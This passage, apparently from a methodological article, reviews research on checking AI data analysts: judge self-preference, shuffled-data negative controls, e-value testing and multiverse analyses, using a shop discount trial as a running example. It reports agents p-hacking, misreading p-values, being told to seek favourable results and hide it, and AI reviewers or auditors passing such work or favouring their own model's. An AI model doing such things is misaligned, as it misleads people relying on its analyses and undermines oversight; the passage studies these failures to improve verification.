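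On code, eight of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 judged 97% of all its tests correctly, so its ratio is probably large because it passed very few of the other models' failures. On a set of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two judges showed a significant preference for their own work. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias on those instructions but did not remove it.

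A model can also approve its own faulty work without favouring it, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may not be able to see why its solution fails. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge accepts both equally often, it is not favouring itself. With this control, about half of the earlier self-preference findings they re-examined lost statistical significance. A later paper, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), also reports no detectable preference for a model's own text over that of other models.

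If models miss their own mistakes because they favour their own work, almost any other model of similar ability would be a better critic. If they miss them because they can't recognise certain kinds of mistake, a different model will help only if it can recognise those kinds.

The best evidence for using a different model comes from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), in which 37 open models solved problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, then checked each other's answers and their own. The researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers the checker accepted. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family than the solver, and least when a model checked itself. The more the checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

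The models trained most heavily in reasoning gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

This seems to conflict with what Gorbett and colleagues found, but in their test neither model had written the statements. Lu and colleagues had the checker examine another model's attempt to solve a problem, which is closer to reviewing an analysis. However, each problem had a known answer, whereas deciding whether "the discount works" is justified also means deciding how much evidence is enough.

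A team with access to only one model should at least have it review the work in a new session. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rate their own code more leniently in the conversation in which they wrote it than in a new one. Telling a model that the code is its own makes little difference.

### Critics that remember earlier drafts

If the shop sends the report back for changes and asks the same critic to look again, the critic's memory of the earlier version may affect its judgement. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for solving open mathematical problems in which one session of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another session of the same model criticises each draft. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but the system clears its memory every three rounds. If a critic with memory accepts a proof, a fresh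 critic must also accept it before the system returns it as a solution.

Schmitt and colleagues entered the system in a contest with ten research problems, where expert referees graded the results. On one problem, the critic with memory accepted the proof in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees agreed that the proof was incomplete and needed major revisions. Both critics were the same model, so the memory of earlier drafts seems the most likely reason for the difference. A critic that sees its requested changes made may conclude that the proof is finished, even though the changes fixed only the problems it had raised.

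This is only one problem, and a critic that rejects more drafts is not always more accurate. On another problem, the critics rejected every draft, but the referees judged the final proof correct, needing only minor revisions.

A third problem, and the closest to the case of the 12 accounts, is that a critic can find an unsupported judgement and still underestimate how much depends on it. A critic accepted a proof that depended on a technical assertion that neither the proof nor its references established. When Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof to GPT-5.5-Pro again, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the assertion was unsupported after reading the referees' reports. The shop should therefore look into minor objections too, especially those about a stated reason such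 as "because they were test accounts".

A fresh session doesn't help if the model misreads the question the same way each time. Schmitt and colleagues also collected open problems from mathematicians, who gave feedback on 21 of the system's attempts. In two of those, the system had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the mathematician meant. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to catch this because it shares the solver's reading of the problem. If the AI analyst takes "Does the discount work?" to mean "Do more customers return?", a critic may well do the same. A different model might take the question to be about profit instead, but only the shop knows which question it meant.

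## Can rerunning the analysis expose an unsupported conclusion?

Besides asking a critic for an opinion on the report, researchers can check a conclusion by testing the AI analyst on cases where the right answer is already known. In a negative control, they run the same procedure on data with nothing to find and count how often the analyst reports a finding anyway.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, explain the logic with a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a convincing result if a claim is true divided by the chance of one if it is false. If an AI analyst would conclude that the discount works just as often when it did nothing as when it worked, the ratio is 1 and the conclusion is not evidence. They argue that the control must go through the whole procedure, including any choice among several analyses, so that it also captures false positives from p-hacking.

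Agents often report effects that do not exist. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports a test on 110 simulated samples in which nothing predicted investment returns. Opus reported outperformance in 34% of the samples, Sol in 16%, Terra in 44% and Qwen3-32B in 35%, compared with 8% for a formal statistical test. The instructions set no significance level, so the agents were not breaking a rule. But even if Opus detected every real effect, a report of outperformance from it would multiply the odds of a real effect by only about 3 (1/0.34).

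### Shuffling away the signal

Rewolinski and colleagues create a negative control by shuffling each column of the user's dataset separately. Each column keeps its values, but the values in a row no longer belong together. After shuffling, the discount file would still contain 400 discounts and 132 repeat purchases, but who bought again would be unrelated to who got the discount.

Suppose an AI analyst accepts any rise as a success. On the real data, it would say "the discount works" every time, because 18% is more than 15%. With a new shuffle for each run, the treated rate would be higher about half the time, so it would still say "the discount works" in about half of its runs. This would show that its conclusion on the real data was unsupported, without anyone having to read the report.

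Rewolinski and colleagues also make small changes that should not affect a competent analyst's conclusion. Each run has one of these five:

- extra columns that have nothing to do with the question
- generic column names, such as "feature1"
- column names swapped around, with the descriptions left as they were
- an opening statement that the answer is surely yes
- an opening statement that the answer is surely no

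Swapping the names is the least harmless of these, since it could mislead a careful person who had no reason to doubt them.

For each change, they ran OpenAI's Codex agent, with the model GPT-5.2-Codex, 20 times on the real data and 20 times on shuffled data, for a total of 200 runs per dataset. Each run ended with a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). Unlike reproduction from a written workflow, every run starts from the question. The agent also makes its own choices, which it would not do in a multiverse analysis.

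### The Yes check and the Overlap check

An analysis passes the Yes check if the mean score on the real data is above 50 by more than chance would explain. To test this, Rewolinski and colleagues draw 10,000 new samples from the 100 real-data scores, allowing repeats. The analysis passes if fewer than 5% of these samples have a mean of 50 or less.

The Overlap check compares the scores on real data with those on shuffled data. It smooths each set of scores into a density curve and measures the area that lies under both:

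overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx, for x from 0 to 100.

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of scores are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Rewolinski and colleagues set the passing threshold at 0.2, though users can choose another.

Here is an invented example with the scores grouped into four bands.

| Centre of band | Share of shuffled runs | Share of real runs | Smaller share |
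|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The mean on the real data is 0.1 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 60. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the analysis easily passes the Yes check. With only five runs, it would be 6 points, and a mean of 60 could be due to chance. The overlap is the sum of the last column, 0.3, so the analysis fails the Overlap check.

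An overlap of 0.3 means that, if a single score is equally likely to have come from real or shuffled data, even the best possible guess about which would be wrong 15% of the time, which is half the overlap. So the AI analyst is responding to something in the data, and scores near 70 never came from shuffled data. A score near 50 is much weaker evidence, because it is only 1.5 times as common on real data as on shuffled data. Failing the Overlap check therefore shows that too many of the runs look like runs on shuffled data, but not that the conclusion is false.

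### Results on eleven datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues applied both checks to 11 datasets from published research.

| Question | Mean, shuffled | Mean, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking instructors get higher ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
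| Do darker-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take hurricanes with feminine names less seriously? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
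| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic readers read faster? | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

A single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11 questions. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" is not well supported for six of them. For five of those six, the mean on the real data was far below 50, so rerunning the analysis on the real data alone would have shown this. The shuffled data changed the verdict only for the schools question.

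Even there, the agent was probably not finding patterns in noise. Its scores on the shuffled school data were mostly low, while its scores on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20. Most of the overlap must therefore come from runs on the real data that ended in "no". A single "yes" about the schools is still unreliable, because the next run might well produce a "no".

When the agent said "yes" to shuffled data, it usually made one of two mistakes. One was misreading p-values. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of a difference, but it reported evidence that children reduce affairs and gave a score of 80. The other mistake was p-hacking. On the shuffled data about children's copying, the agent found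 no effect of age and no difference in most of its other comparisons, but answered 70 because a few sites differed.

Since nobody knows the true answers for the real datasets, Rewolinski and colleagues also built artificial outcomes with a known amount of signal. When the outcomes were pure noise, every dataset failed both checks. As they added signal, the scores generally rose and the overlap fell, except on two questions where the signal pointed the other way.

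The checks can also compare the real data with data that contains a small effect instead of none. When the comparison data had an effect explaining 1% of the variation in the outcome, the mortgage and football datasets no longer passed. This version would suit the shop better if a tiny rise in repeat purchases wouldn't cover the cost of the discount.

The main drawback is that the shop would need 200 complete analyses to check one answer in the same way. Samples of 5 to 10 runs gave the same verdict as the full set more than 95% of the time for 8 of the 11 datasets. But the school data needed about 50 runs before even half of the samples agreed, and the mortgage data needed about 100. Since the full set had only 100 runs of each kind, agreement at 100 runs is close to guaranteed, and the mortgage verdict may not have settled at all. Using only two or three runs can be misleading, because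 the Yes check reports overwhelming evidence if they all happen to score above 50.

### Can a model predict what a rerun would find?

The shop could save most of that cost if a critic could tell from one analysis whether the conclusion would hold up. Rewolinski and colleagues tested this by having a second session of the same model read each analysis, including its code, without running anything. The session estimated how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would score higher. They compared its estimate with the share of the actual runs that did.

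The two were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on shuffled data (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical order). Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, so the model was mostly hedging.

Some of this may be due to the question. When nearly all runs agree, as they did about the instructors, it is mostly luck whether the next one scores 69 or 71. But that doesn't explain the result on shuffled data, where a few runs scored 70 or 80 although the means were all between 7 and 32. A good critic should have recognised those scores as unusually high. The estimates, which Rewolinski and colleagues call self-reported confidence, came from a fresh session that had not done the analysis. So this is also evidence that having a critic only read an analysis is a poor substitute for rerunning it.

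### Biases that disappear with the signal

Suppose the shop had given the discount mainly to its regular customers, who would have bought again anyway. Every run on the real data would produce a large difference between the groups. Shuffling would remove that difference, because it also breaks the link between being a regular customer and getting the discount. The analysis would pass both checks, even though the difference would not show whether the discount works.

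The exclusion of the 12 accounts could go undetected in the same way. If they were all control accounts that had bought again, dropping them would create most of the gap between 15% and 18%. On shuffled data, dropping 12 accounts would make almost no difference.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, show how often models accept this kind of bias. They built 150 flawed claims about brain scans. In 42 of them, the two groups came largely from different scanning sites, so differences between scanners could look like differences between patients. Another 42 had shuffled diagnoses, and the rest had other flaws. GPT-5.5 judged each claim from a summary of the statistical results, including how strongly site was related to group. It accepted 29% of the claims, and 95% of those it accepted had the site problem, which means it accepted nearly all of the 42 claims with that problem but only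 about 2 of the other 108. A model can therefore be good at rejecting noise and still accept almost every biased comparison, even when it is given evidence of the bias.

Wei and colleagues instead use a fixed rule that blocks a claim if the groups differ by site or scanner and the analysis leaves that variable out. The rule blocked all 42 claims, but they had designed those claims to break it. A rule like this also cannot catch a bias that nobody measured. On 15 real claims that the literature does not support, their strictest set of rules accepted 13%, no better than requiring a significant result in every dataset.

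A conclusion can also be stable and wrong for no such reason. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of gene statistics and repeated each request ten times. When asked for the top 20 genes from a borderline group, GPT-5.2 gave the same list every time, which would have reassured anyone checking by rerunning, but only about 5 of its 20 genes were on the list that the statistics implied. The models worked from the table without running code, so an AI analyst that runs code might do better.

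Rewolinski and colleagues tested mainly one agent, on published datasets that it may have seen in training. Their checks also assess how the agent usually answers a question, not whether the reasons in a particular report are sound.

### Testing several implications of a claim

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called POPPER that runs a series of different tests of the same hypothesis. One agent proposes a measurable effect that should exist if the hypothesis is true, along with a null hypothesis that there is no such effect. This agent sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables. A second model, the relevance checker, rejects tests that have too little to do with the main hypothesis. Another agent then writes the code and reports a p-value.

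The system converts each p-value into an e-value, which measures evidence against the null hypothesis, and multiplies the e-values together. In the published example, about whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the immune protein interleukin-2 (IL-2), the conversion works out to e = 0.5/√p.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
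| Does ZAP70's activity rise and fall with that of IL-2 pathway genes? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that affect ZAP70's activity also affect the IL-2 pathway? | No result | | |
| Do people with rare ZAP70 variants have unusual immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The final product is half of 2.67 × 23.1, so the system seems to have given the test without a result a p-value of 1. The system stops and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false positive rate the user will tolerate. With α at 10%, the threshold is 10.

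This limit holds because a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when there is no effect. The e-value, 0.5/√p, averages 1 over that range, so each test leaves the product of e-values unchanged on average. The product starts at 1 and is never negative, so it can reach 10 at most one time in ten; otherwise its average would be above 1. The false positive rate therefore stays at or below 10%, even though the system decides after each test whether to run another. The discount trial's p-value of 0.25 would give an e-value of 1, which is no evidence either way.

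Fa and Culjak want agents to search mainly for ways a claim could fail. POPPER instead tests whether the opposite of the claim can be rejected, so every rejection counts in the claim's favour.

### What the limit on false positives depends on

The first of Huang and colleagues' three assumptions is that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every test is true too. A test of whether treated customers visited the shop's website more often would break this assumption, because the discount email could bring them to the site even if the discount did not increase purchases. A biased comparison also breaks it, because regular customers buy more even if the discount has no effect.

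The second assumption is that each p-value is valid given all the data used so far. This requires choosing a correct statistical test, which Miao and colleagues found models often fail to do on hard questions. It also rules out choosing a test after seeing its result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured how often this leads to false positives in experiments with no true effect. When eleven models could revise their analysis over ten rounds after seeing the results, 11.1% of the experiments ended in a false positive, compared with an expected 5%. Fixing each analysis before revealing its data reduced the rate to 6.8%, about the same as the 7.5% for the models' first analyses.

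Reusing data breaks the second assumption too, which would be a problem for a shop with only one file. Suppose a test on that file gave a p-value of 0.04, and the agent ran it three times with trivial changes. Each e-value would be 2.5, and their product, 15.6, would pass the threshold without any new evidence. To avoid this, the shop would have to divide its customers between the tests, which would make each test weaker. The assumption also requires that the model did not learn from the data in training, which is doubtful for well-known public datasets.

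The third assumption is the easiest to meet. The decision to stop must depend only on the data used up to that point.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives on shuffled data with the limit set at 10%. The table shows the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a general benchmark and two sets of genetic hypotheses.

| Version | General benchmark | IL-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
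| Full system | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

The full system stayed close to the limit and accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses, but it relies on the models meeting its assumptions. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate was 23% on the general benchmark and 78% on the IL-2 genes. The relevance checker, a kind of critic, was also somewhat lenient, rating 85% of 90 proposed tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% for human raters. These models are all old, and newer ones may meet the assumptions more reliably. However, shuffling removes bias along with the signal, so the false positive rates don't show how often the system would accept a biased comparison.

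As with a critic's precision, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true falls when true hypotheses are rare, even with a 10% false positive rate. If only 10 of a company's 100 ideas work, the system might accept 6 good ones and 9 bad ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest stricter thresholds when testing many hypotheses. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes software that adjusts the threshold as new hypotheses arrive. A computer-checked proof shows that this limits the share of false discoveries if the software meets four conditions.

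## What if several analytic choices are defensible?

Suppose the 18% and 15% in the discount report are the shares of customers who bought again within 90 days. A second AI analyst counts only purchases within 30 days. It finds 52 buyers among the 400 treated customers (13%) and 32 among the 400 controls (8%). The difference is statistically significant (p about 0.02), so it concludes that the discount works. A careful analyst using the 90-day figures would report no clear effect. The shop never said how soon a customer had to return, so a critic that reads either report alone has no good reason to reject it.

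The choice between 30 and 90 days is a fork, which is an analytic choice with two or more defensible options. Dropping the 12 accounts "because they were test accounts" rests instead on a factual claim that someone can look up. A critic should object to an unchecked factual claim, but at a fork it can only point out that the report chose one option when others were also defensible.

Human experts also disagree when several analytic choices are defensible. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known study in which 29 research teams used the same football data to test whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. When Rewolinski and colleagues asked one agent much the same question, its answers passed both of their checks on real and shuffled data. A conclusion can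 therefore be stable for one agent even though competent analysts disagree about it.

### Opposing conclusions that pass review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether reviewers approve analyses that contradict each other. They chose four disputed questions, such as whether immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state. For each question, they gave Claude Code agents one of two opposing beliefs and told them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. With 20 agents for each belief, this produced 160 reports.

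On all four questions, the reported effects leaned towards the assigned beliefs. On immigration, the gap between the two camps was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same survey. Yet a GPT-5.4 reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and it passed reports from the two camps at similar rates. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field also judged each of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78%).

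The agents' logs show how their beliefs affected the results. The two groups had nearly the same results in the first round, then diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. At one point, two agents had almost identical negative estimates of the effect of immigration. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated its estimate as evidence, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Adjusting for such differences is standard practice, so a reviewer who saw only the final model would have little reason to suspect that a belief had prompted the adjustment.

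The reviewers saw only a summary of the final model, about as detailed as a published paper's methods section, without the code or the other 99 models. Their approval is also weaker evidence of quality than the pass rates suggest. The human reviewers often disagreed, and the published agreement figures imply that the AI reviewer rejected only 4 of the 9 reports that most humans rejected, with a kappa of about 0.2, so some approved reports probably contained real errors. The study is good evidence that this kind of review lets opposing conclusions through, but it doesn't show that all of those conclusions were equally defensible.

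A stated belief does not always have this effect. Alizadeh and colleagues told their two agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and gave them data from the same international survey. The agents' average estimates barely moved, and neither agent's verdicts changed by more than chance could explain. One possible reason is that those agents reported all their models, whereas Miao and colleagues made each agent pick one out of 100, which gives a belief much more opportunity to affect the result. The two studies also used different models.

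### An auditor that reads the whole transcript

Bertran and colleagues gave their critic, which they call an auditor, much more to read. They also told every AI analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, so that analysts would not disagree merely because they were measuring different things. The three datasets were the football data, a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys that record how much television news people watch. Four models analysed the data under five personas, which are instructions that set the analyst's attitude. One persona was neutral, one had the analyst expect the hypothesis to be false, and one had it expect the hypothesis to be true. A fourth told the analyst to search widely for the most favourable defensible result, and a fifth pressed harder for such a result and told the analyst to keep quiet about it.

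The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each full transcript, including the code and its output. It scored 13 aspects of the analysis from 0 to 10, including whether the analyst had estimated the right quantity, respected the way the data were collected, tried reasonable alternatives, and drawn a conclusion that matched the size and uncertainty of the effect. It then gave an overall verdict. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

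| Persona | Share of runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| Expects the hypothesis to be false | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Expects the hypothesis to be true | 22% |
| Searches for support | 53% |
| Searches harder and keeps quiet about it | 57% |

The auditor clearly noticed much of the searching. But the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported still differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs narrowed this gap, especially on the programming trial, but did not close it. The two personas given just an expectation differed only modestly, so most of the gap came from instructions that amounted to a request to p-hack. The auditor passed 43% of the runs under the most extreme persona, although it could read everything the analyst had tried.

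A critic of the discount report should therefore see the prompt as well as the transcript, since whoever wrote the prompt may have asked for good news. Bertran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

The researchers leave open how to evaluate an auditor like theirs, so its recall and false alarm rate are unknown, and the 67% doesn't estimate how many runs were sound. In just under 1% of runs, the analyst got the direction of the result backwards, for example by calling a hypothesis supported when the estimate was in the opposite direction. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently, and the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the signs. The auditor also rejected only 18% of the analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its own model, compared with 26% to 48% for the other three models. Sonnet may have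 done better work, but the auditor may also have favored its own model's work, and the study's design can't separate the two explanations.

### Peer review among 150 agents

Review might still help if it led analysts towards the best option for each choice. Gao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When AI Analysts Disagree*. They had 150 Claude Code agents each examine six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a large US share fund.

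The agents disagreed most about trading volume. Those that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, and the choice of measure explained 95% of the variation between them. Both answers can be right, because the dollar value of trading can rise while the number of shares traded falls if share prices rise. A critic would be correct to approve either analysis, but a reader who saw only one would miss the opposite trend in the other measure.

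Each agent then received written reviews from two AI reviewers and revised its report. In response, 42% of the agents changed their measure, but the spread of the middle half of the estimates changed by less than 11% on every hypothesis. Across the six hypotheses, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle of the group and 36% moved away from it.

Finally, the agents saw the five reports with the highest ratings and revised again. This time the spread shrank by 80% to 99% within the groups of agents that converged on the same kind of measure. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation, and the results on the volume question support that explanation. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the top reports had contained a convincing argument for one measure, the agents should have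 moved mostly in one direction. Two analysts that agree after reading each other's work may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

The agents' choice of measure also varied with the model they ran. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet tested whether one price change predicts the next, while all of those running Claude Opus instead compared price swings over shorter and longer periods. To measure volume, 34 of the 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Someone who reran the volume analysis only with Codex would see little disagreement and might never learn that the answer depends on the measure.

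### Listing the forks before running them

Repeated runs are a wasteful way to find forks, because most of them turn up the same few. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst instead lists the forks, runs every defensible combination of options and reports the spread of results. Suppose the shop's analysis has a second fork, over whether an order the customer later returned counts as buying again. Two forks with two options each give four combinations.

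| Period | Returned orders | Treated | Controls | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Count | 52 of 400 | 32 of 400 | 5.0 points | 0.02 |
| 30 days | Don't count | 44 of 400 | 31 of 400 | 3.3 points | 0.11 |
| 90 days | Count | 72 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 3.0 points | 0.25 |
| 90 days | Don't count | 58 of 400 | 59 of 400 | -0.3 points | 0.92 |

A report that gave only the first row would be accurate and would pass most reviews. The full table shows that the case for the discount depends on counting quick purchases, including those customers returned.

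Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published studies. After one agent has reproduced a paper's main estimates from its data and code, four others take over:

1. The first lists the forks. It proposed between 138 and 266 options per paper, each tied to a named file or variable.
2. The second rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to measure what the paper's claim is about, suit the study's design and not duplicate another option. This agent also chooses which forks to combine and how to compute the p-values.
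3. The third writes and runs the code for the whole grid of combinations.
4. The fourth checks the code against the list of forks and recomputes three random combinations itself. If it finds a serious error, the code goes back.

No agent checks its own work. The second agent makes its decisions before anyone has estimated an alternative, so it can't rule out an option based on its result.

Across ten papers from a management journal, the code reviews found five errors serious enough to make the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent had used an invalid shuffling procedure and called it a randomisation test. Another had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, in a way that let the real effect influence the result. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught them before any human looked. But nobody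 planted errors in the code, so the share of errors the reviewer catches is unknown.

The reviews could also change a conclusion. One paper studied a policy that began on a single date, and the system compared the results with those for 172 fake dates. The reviewer objected that many of the fake dates were too close to the real one. Moving them farther away changed the overall p-value from about 0.1 to 0.035. The objection was sound, but it led to a new analytic choice after the code had run once.

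### What survived in ten papers

The system's main measure is the survival rate, the share of combinations that keep the sign of the published effect and have a p-value below 0.05, using the method chosen in advance. For the claim that the discount works, it would be one in four (25%). Gao and Xiao also measure how much each fork matters by comparing the survival rates of its options. In the shop example, half of the 30-day combinations survive and none of the 90-day ones do, a difference of 50 percentage points.

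Gao and Xiao ran the whole procedure on the ten papers with Claude agents, then repeated it with GPT-5.6-sol, which had no access to the first results. The table compares the two runs, and the last column shows whether Gao and Xiao thought both led to the same overall reading of the paper.

| Paper | Sign kept (Claude) | Survival (Claude) | Survival (GPT) | Same reading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% | No |
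| B | 72% | 9% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% | Yes |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | 0% | No |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| F, secondary analysis | 68% | 20% | 0% | Yes |
| G | 95% | 17% | 6% | Yes |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% | No |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% | No |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% | Yes |

Most of the published effects kept their direction in the Claude run, but most lost statistical significance in the majority of combinations. One exception was the main result of paper F, which stayed significant in 67% of combinations. The GPT run did not cover this result.

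A true claim can have a low survival rate, because a trial as small as the shop's can easily miss a real effect. It's also possible for a claim to have a high rate without being true. Of the 91 combinations that survived for paper J, 90 also found an "effect" before the treatment had begun, which suggests that the treated group was different from the start.

The system also checked the papers' claims about their own analytic choices, and in five of the ten it found an explicit claim that the paper's own data contradicted. One paper reported that its results did not change when the standard errors accounted for treatment being assigned to whole groups, but every main result lost significance with that adjustment. Both AI and human analysts often include such reassurances in their reports, and a critic with permission to run code can test them directly.

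All this cost between $28 and $96 per paper and took a median of about three hours of agent time. A human study that inspired the 150-agent experiment involved 164 teams and took roughly 27 person-years of work.

### Who decides which forks count?

The best argument for reporting a distribution is that a single analysis can't show whether its result is typical. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents sample and record many analyses. In the human studies of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses had an m-value below 0.05. If the researchers had picked at random from the same range of analyses as the agents, only about 5% would have. The excess could come from selective reporting or from researchers using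 sound methods that the agents rarely try.

That second explanation points to the main objection to any multiverse, that somebody has to decide what goes into it. In the table of ten papers, the three with the highest survival rates in the Claude run (D, J and A) all had rates of zero in the GPT run. The three with the highest rates in the GPT run (I, H and B) had rates of 10% or lower in the Claude run. Gao and Xiao count six of the ten overall readings as matching, including the one for paper J, even though its rates were 47% and 0%. They argue that both runs cast doubt on that paper for different reasons.

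Much of the disagreement was about how to compute p-values. The two runs chose different methods on papers A, D and H, and on D, GPT judged that there were too few treated and untreated units for any p-value to be informative. A newer model, GPT-6-astra, also judged these three papers and paper B. It agreed with both earlier models on B, where textbooks give a clear answer, and endorsed none of the proposed methods on A.

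In Paper I, one missing fork made a large difference. The treated and comparison groups had already been moving apart before the treatment, by almost as much as the published effect. The Claude agents corrected for this in every combination, but GPT never proposed the correction. The survival rate was 10% with the correction and 46% without it. In every case Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out a fork made the conclusion look more robust, although omitting an option that supports the conclusion would make it look less robust.

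A survival rate is therefore much less objective than it looks, and quoting one without the list of forks would replace one unsupported judgement with another. The list is more useful than the rate. A reader who thinks that returned orders should never count can delete those rows from the shop's table and see what remains, which is impossible with a single reported result. The shop also learns more from "The answer depends on whether you count 30 days or 90" than from "25% survival".

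Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied the same approach at a much larger scale, to 324 papers with 62,409 combinations in total. Among the papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, an average of 68% of combinations kept the published sign, but only 25% also had a p-value below 0.10. In 16% of these papers, a single choice decided the result.

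The agents sometimes ruled out an option that the paper itself had used. Putting those options back raised average support only from 23% to 26% in the papers where this was possible, so strict rulings don't explain the low support. Difficulty in rebuilding the data may explain more of it. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers, and they reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for claims they could reproduce and 14% for the rest.

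Gao and Xiao warn against expecting a credible study to hold under every defensible combination of choices. Some options add noise or change what the estimate means. If referees demanded that every check succeed, authors might also report only the checks that did.

Analysts can also leave fewer choices open by writing down what they have decided. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it. Their estimates clustered around the team's own. Before the trial starts, the shop could write down which period it will use and how it will treat returned orders.

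### Choices that agents leave out

If many researchers rely on the same few models, their analyses could become alike, an effect called homogenisation. A multiverse analysis could then miss a whole branch of analytic choices because no agent proposes it.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models from their Claude Code and Codex runs with those of 20 human teams working on the same immigration question. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 models per run, compared with 16 per human team, and its models differed from one another about as much as the human ones did. Codex fitted about as many as the humans, but its models were much more alike. On a measure of overlap where 1 means identical choices, a typical pair of Codex models scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for a pair of human models. The researchers say that Codex matched human diversity, which is true of the number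 of models but not of how much they varied.

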